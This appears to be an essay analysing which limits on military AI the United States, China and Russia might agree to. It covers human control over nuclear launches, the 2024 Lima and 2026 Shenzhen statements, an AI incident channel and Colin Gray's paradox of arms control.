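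*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a replacement for New START. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

Bad relations contributed to this outcome, and China's growing arsenal probably did too. Parity is much harder to define for three states than for two. If the United States wanted as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wanted as many as the United States and China combined, both could succeed only if China had none. The main rivalry in AI is still between two countries, which makes it simpler than the current nuclear one.

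Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and made no commitment to cut their arsenals (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). The Arms Control Association noted that Xi's statement left out China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before it would join arms control. That morning, Trump had told Fox News that the Chinese were asking whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. If he described the exchange accurately, China has put a number on the cuts it wants, which it has not done in public.

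Nuclear talks have ended over other disputes. China dropped its talks with the United States after a single meeting in November 2023, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, and the United States broke off its dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Talks on military AI could end the same way, even if negotiators had solved every technical problem.

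## Which limits on military AI come closest to being achievable

Some limits require so little of governments that states may agree to them even when relations are bad. The table scores four candidates by how much military value states would give up, how clear the limit is, whether rivals could check compliance, how many states must join, and how far the limit would favour one rival over another. The scores are judgements, and "good" means that the condition makes a limit easier to reach.

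| | Human control over nuclear use | Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Limits on AI targeting advice | Ban on all military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Good: no nuclear power is known to want launches without a human order. | Fair: armies could steer drones by hand instead, but would lose more of them to jamming. | Poor: armies already use this software and value its speed. | Poor: armies would lose everything from missile defence to supply planning. |
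| Clarity | Good: everyone knows what it means for a person to order a launch. | Good: a rule against machines hunting people is easy to grasp, though it leaves out vehicle crews. | Poor: no obvious line separates a real check from a rubber stamp. | Poor: nobody can say where ordinary software ends and AI begins. |
| Verifiability | Poor: no state would let a rival inspect its nuclear command system. | Poor: wreckage rarely shows whether a person chose the target. | Poor: the evidence is in logs that armies keep secret. | Poor: military and civilian software look too much alike. |
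| Number of states | Good: the United States, Russia and China own most of the world's warheads. | Poor: dozens of states and some armed groups could build these weapons. | Fair: few states can run a whole campaign this way, but simpler versions will spread. | Poor: almost every armed force has some use for AI. |
| Relative gains | Good: the rule sets no ratio between arsenals. | Fair: an army short of soldiers would lose more than one with plenty. | Poor: the side with the better software would give up more. | Poor: the leader in AI would give up its lead. |

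Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because a poor score can ruin one limit and hardly matter to another. Human control over nuclear use is almost impossible to verify, but that does little harm if nobody gains by cheating. In Coe and Vaynman's model, with the earlier values (δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, k = 0.2), a deal holds even when a state has no chance of catching its rival before the rival succeeds, provided that successful cheating brings less than about 1.8. Good detection was necessary in the earlier examples because that gain was set at 3 or 4. A ban on drones that hunt people gets the same poor score for verification, but the problem is much more serious there because an army whose radio links are jammed has a lot to gain by cheating.

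### The nuclear pledge from 2022 to 2024

In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. They described this as consistent with long-standing policy, so none claimed to be giving anything up. Britain had already promised in its defence AI strategy that June to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control, and the Pentagon repeated the pledge in its nuclear policy review that October.

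American officials then tried to get other countries to make the same promise. They put it in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, but dropped it from the version they opened to other governments that November. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the three countries' promise.

On 16 November 2024, China more or less committed to keeping human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for it at a meeting in Lima. Both governments put this in their official accounts of the meeting. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Washington had not thought China was about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI. He valued the statement because the two countries had agreed on so little else about nuclear weapons.

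The Lima statement is narrower than the 2022 promise because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but leaves out "informing" that decision, such as detecting an attack and advising a president on how to respond. Under the Lima wording, software could judge whether a missile warning is real, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, as long as a person still gave the final order.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026

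Almost everything the public knows about the Trump–Xi understanding comes from a television interview that Bessent gave on 20 November 2026, the day after the two presidents met in Shenzhen. He described it in several ways, which Lawder and Chiacu quote, and they would have very different effects. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

| Bessent's wording | What it would rule out |
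|---|---|
| Humans involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" | A great deal, including ship guns that fire at missiles without anyone's approval |
| No autonomy for "major military actions" | Perhaps a nuclear launch or a large missile strike, but probably not one drone attacking one truck |
| No "major military operation" launched without a human being involved | Software that starts a campaign by itself, which no army is known to want |

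Bessent did not define "major", and he did not mention nuclear weapons, though a nuclear launch would surely count. Under the last wording, a general could order an offensive and then let ten thousand drones choose their own targets, since a human was involved in launching the offensive. Involvement is also weaker than control, because an officer who approves whatever the software proposes is still involved.

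Beijing's account does not confirm the agreement. According to China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The report presents this as Xi's call about AI in general and mentions no agreement on military AI, although it says the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. Xi had used much the same phrase at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Bessent may have described Trump's acceptance of a familiar Chinese line as an agreement about armed forces, or the leaders may have gone further in private than Xinhua reported.

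Neither government appears to have published a joint text, and Trump described the understanding more loosely than Bessent did. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition". The 2026 understanding may reach further than the Lima statement, but the evidence that China agreed to it is weaker. The Lima statement is still the firmer commitment, since neither government is known to have withdrawn it.

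Russia has taken part in none of this. Its published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, which implies a human decision, but Russia is not known to have promised anything about the role of software. The dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin announced in Shenzhen would be an obvious place to ask for such a promise. For now, the pledge leaves out the country that has the largest nuclear arsenal and that built the Perimeter retaliation system.

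### The incident channel

The United States and China have a more practical arrangement for accidents. After their September 2026 summit, the White House announced a dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel. In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, ABC News reported.

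A channel for sending alerts helps if an attacker would be less likely to use it than a government that has had an accident. Suppose American drones enter Chinese airspace and Beijing thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Washington did it deliberately. If Washington would send an alert after 80 percent of accidents but only 20 percent of deliberate incursions, receiving one lowers Beijing's estimate to about 10 percent. The estimate would stay at 30 percent if Washington were equally likely to send an alert in both cases.

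Silence also becomes more informative. With the same figures, the absence of an alert would raise the estimate to about 0.63. That is a problem between two governments that have left calls unanswered to show resolve. They could reduce it by agreeing in advance which incidents require an alert, because silence after a minor malfunction would then mean little.

Trump agreed to the channel for reporting accidents but resisted anything stronger. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is" and saying that China felt the same. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) says he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The channel was probably one of the easier things to agree on because it doesn't threaten that lead.

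### The optimistic argument

The case for limits on particular uses of AI rests on three premises, and human control over nuclear use fits them best.

Some military uses of AI endanger the government that adopts them. A government that lets software launch nuclear weapons, for example, may be destroyed in retaliation for the software's mistake. It therefore has a reason to keep a person in charge of launches whatever its rival does. Unlike a player in the prisoner's dilemma, it gains nothing by handing launches to software when its rival doesn't, so its rival has little reason to worry about cheating.

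This is usually true, but a government that expects a surprise attack on its leaders may see things differently, and this kind of fear led to Perimeter. Suppose automatic retaliation adds a 0.1 percent chance each year of launching by mistake. It also discourages a surprise attack, because an attacker can no longer hope to escape retaliation by killing the leadership. In a calm year, that might lower the chance of an attack by 0.01 percentage points, so if the two disasters are equally terrible, the system adds more risk than it removes. In a severe crisis, leaders might believe it would lower the chance by a full percentage point, and the same system would then seem worth the risk.

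*Few states are involved.* Each nuclear-armed government can keep people in charge of its own weapons without waiting for the more than one hundred other states in the Geneva talks to agree. A deal between the United States and China would still leave out some of the governments under the most time pressure. Missiles fired between India and Pakistan could arrive within minutes, which might tempt either country to automate more of its response.

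The rule "a person orders every launch" is nearly as easy to understand as "no gas", and states would not first have to settle the definitions of autonomy that diplomats have debated for years. The rule becomes more complicated if it also covers the software that detects attacks. Leaders already depend on computers for that warning, so the rule would have to specify how much checking people must do.

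If all three premises hold, governments can reach a limit without trusting each other or admitting inspectors. But the argument covers very little of military AI. Drones that hunt people do not satisfy the first two premises, because their mistakes mostly harm other people and many states can build them. Targeting advice does not satisfy the third. A commander may also accept wrongly chosen targets in exchange for speed, as long as most of the victims are on the other side.

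### Gray's paradox

Pessimists reply that states agree easily only to limits they don't need. The strategist Colin Gray, who advised the Reagan administration on arms control, made this argument about arms control in general in *House of Cards* (1992). States that might fight each other need arms control, but they also want weapons that would help them win and suspect each other of cheating, so they refuse the limits that would matter. Friendly states can agree easily, but they weren't going to fight. For example, Britain and France could sign a treaty limiting their nuclear forces against each other, but it wouldn't make anyone safer.

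Armies want AI mostly where it gives them an advantage, such as finding targets faster or using drones that keep working when jammed. Governments will refuse limits on these uses, and Vaynman and Volpe expect that governments could not verify such limits anyway. That leaves only promises not to do things no army planned to do. If a government later changes its mind, perhaps in a crisis, an unverifiable promise won't stop it.

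The collapse of the naval treaties as Japan turned to conquest fits Gray's paradox, and so does the Moscow Treaty of 2002. The 1972 agreements are harder to reconcile with it, because two hostile governments used them to cap weapons that both valued. The paradox therefore describes a real tendency that has exceptions.

Arms control can be useful even if hostility always makes agreement harder. Let h, between 0 and 1, stand for how hostile two states are. Suppose a limit's usefulness equals h, so it rises with hostility, while the chance of agreeing to it falls as 1 − h. The expected benefit is then h(1 − h), which is 0.09 for both near-friends (h = 0.1) and bitter enemies (h = 0.9), but reaches its maximum of 0.25 for rivals in between (h = 0.5). On these assumptions, arms control does the most good between rivals who distrust each other but don't want a war, which roughly describes the United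 States and China now.

Optimists can make a better reply than this arithmetic by pointing out that Gray treats hostility as if it determined what states want from every weapon. Two governments can want very much to defeat each other and still not want a computer to start the war. A false alarm is more dangerous when relations are worse, because leaders are more likely to believe it. So hostility can increase the need for human control without making either side want to give it up.

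The pessimists' best answer is that each government would then keep a person in charge even without an agreement. If so, the pledge is achievable but may add nothing.

### Promising to give up what nobody wants

A promise of this kind has a close precedent, which shows that a promise that requires almost no sacrifice can still help if a country changes its machines because of it. In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other's countries. Neither country could check the other's missiles, and either could restore the old targets within minutes. Clinton made a similar agreement with China in 1998. These agreements did nothing to prevent a deliberate attack, but American missiles are now normally set to land in the open ocean, so one launched by accident would be less likely to hit a city.

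As far as the public record shows, no comparable change has followed the pledges on human control. A rival also learns very little from them, since a government that secretly planned to automate its launches could sign as readily as one that never would. A refusal might be more informative, since it is odd to refuse a promise that requires no sacrifice. But the British and American votes against the UN resolution on nuclear command showed that even a refusal is weak evidence.

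The pledge probably matters more inside governments than between them. Armed forces decide years in advance what a new command system must do. An official who wants to keep a human step in the design can point to a presidential commitment, while someone who wants to remove it has to ask for an exception. In the United States, Congress has strengthened the first official's position by declaring in the defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. The commitment may not survive a severe crisis, but engineers can't redesign a command system in a week, so a human step already in place when the crisis starts will probably stay.

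Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that some government will one day want to automate its launches and, if one does, a 10 percent chance that the pledge would stop it. The pledge then has a 0.5 percent chance of preventing automation. That would hardly justify the diplomats' time for most weapons, but it does for a mistake that could kill many millions of people, provided the pledge doesn't take the place of something better.

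That last condition is the weakest. Bessent listed the November understanding among the major achievements of Trump's trip, though nobody has said what either military must do differently. If leaders can claim credit for controlling military AI without saying what their militaries must change, they have less reason to push for limits their generals would resist.

The more useful next step would be to add the 2022 promise about "informing" decisions to the understanding with China. Both governments could promise that no warning of a nuclear attack will reach their leaders until people have checked it against two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radar. The United States already tries to confirm attacks this way. The rule would take up a few of the minutes a leader has to decide, and it would be harder to follow for a state that has fewer sensors or fears a very fast strike.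 Although it would be as hard to verify as the present pledge, it would cover the kind of mistake that nearly caused a disaster in 1983. The two governments could start by describing their current procedures to each other in their existing AI dialogue.
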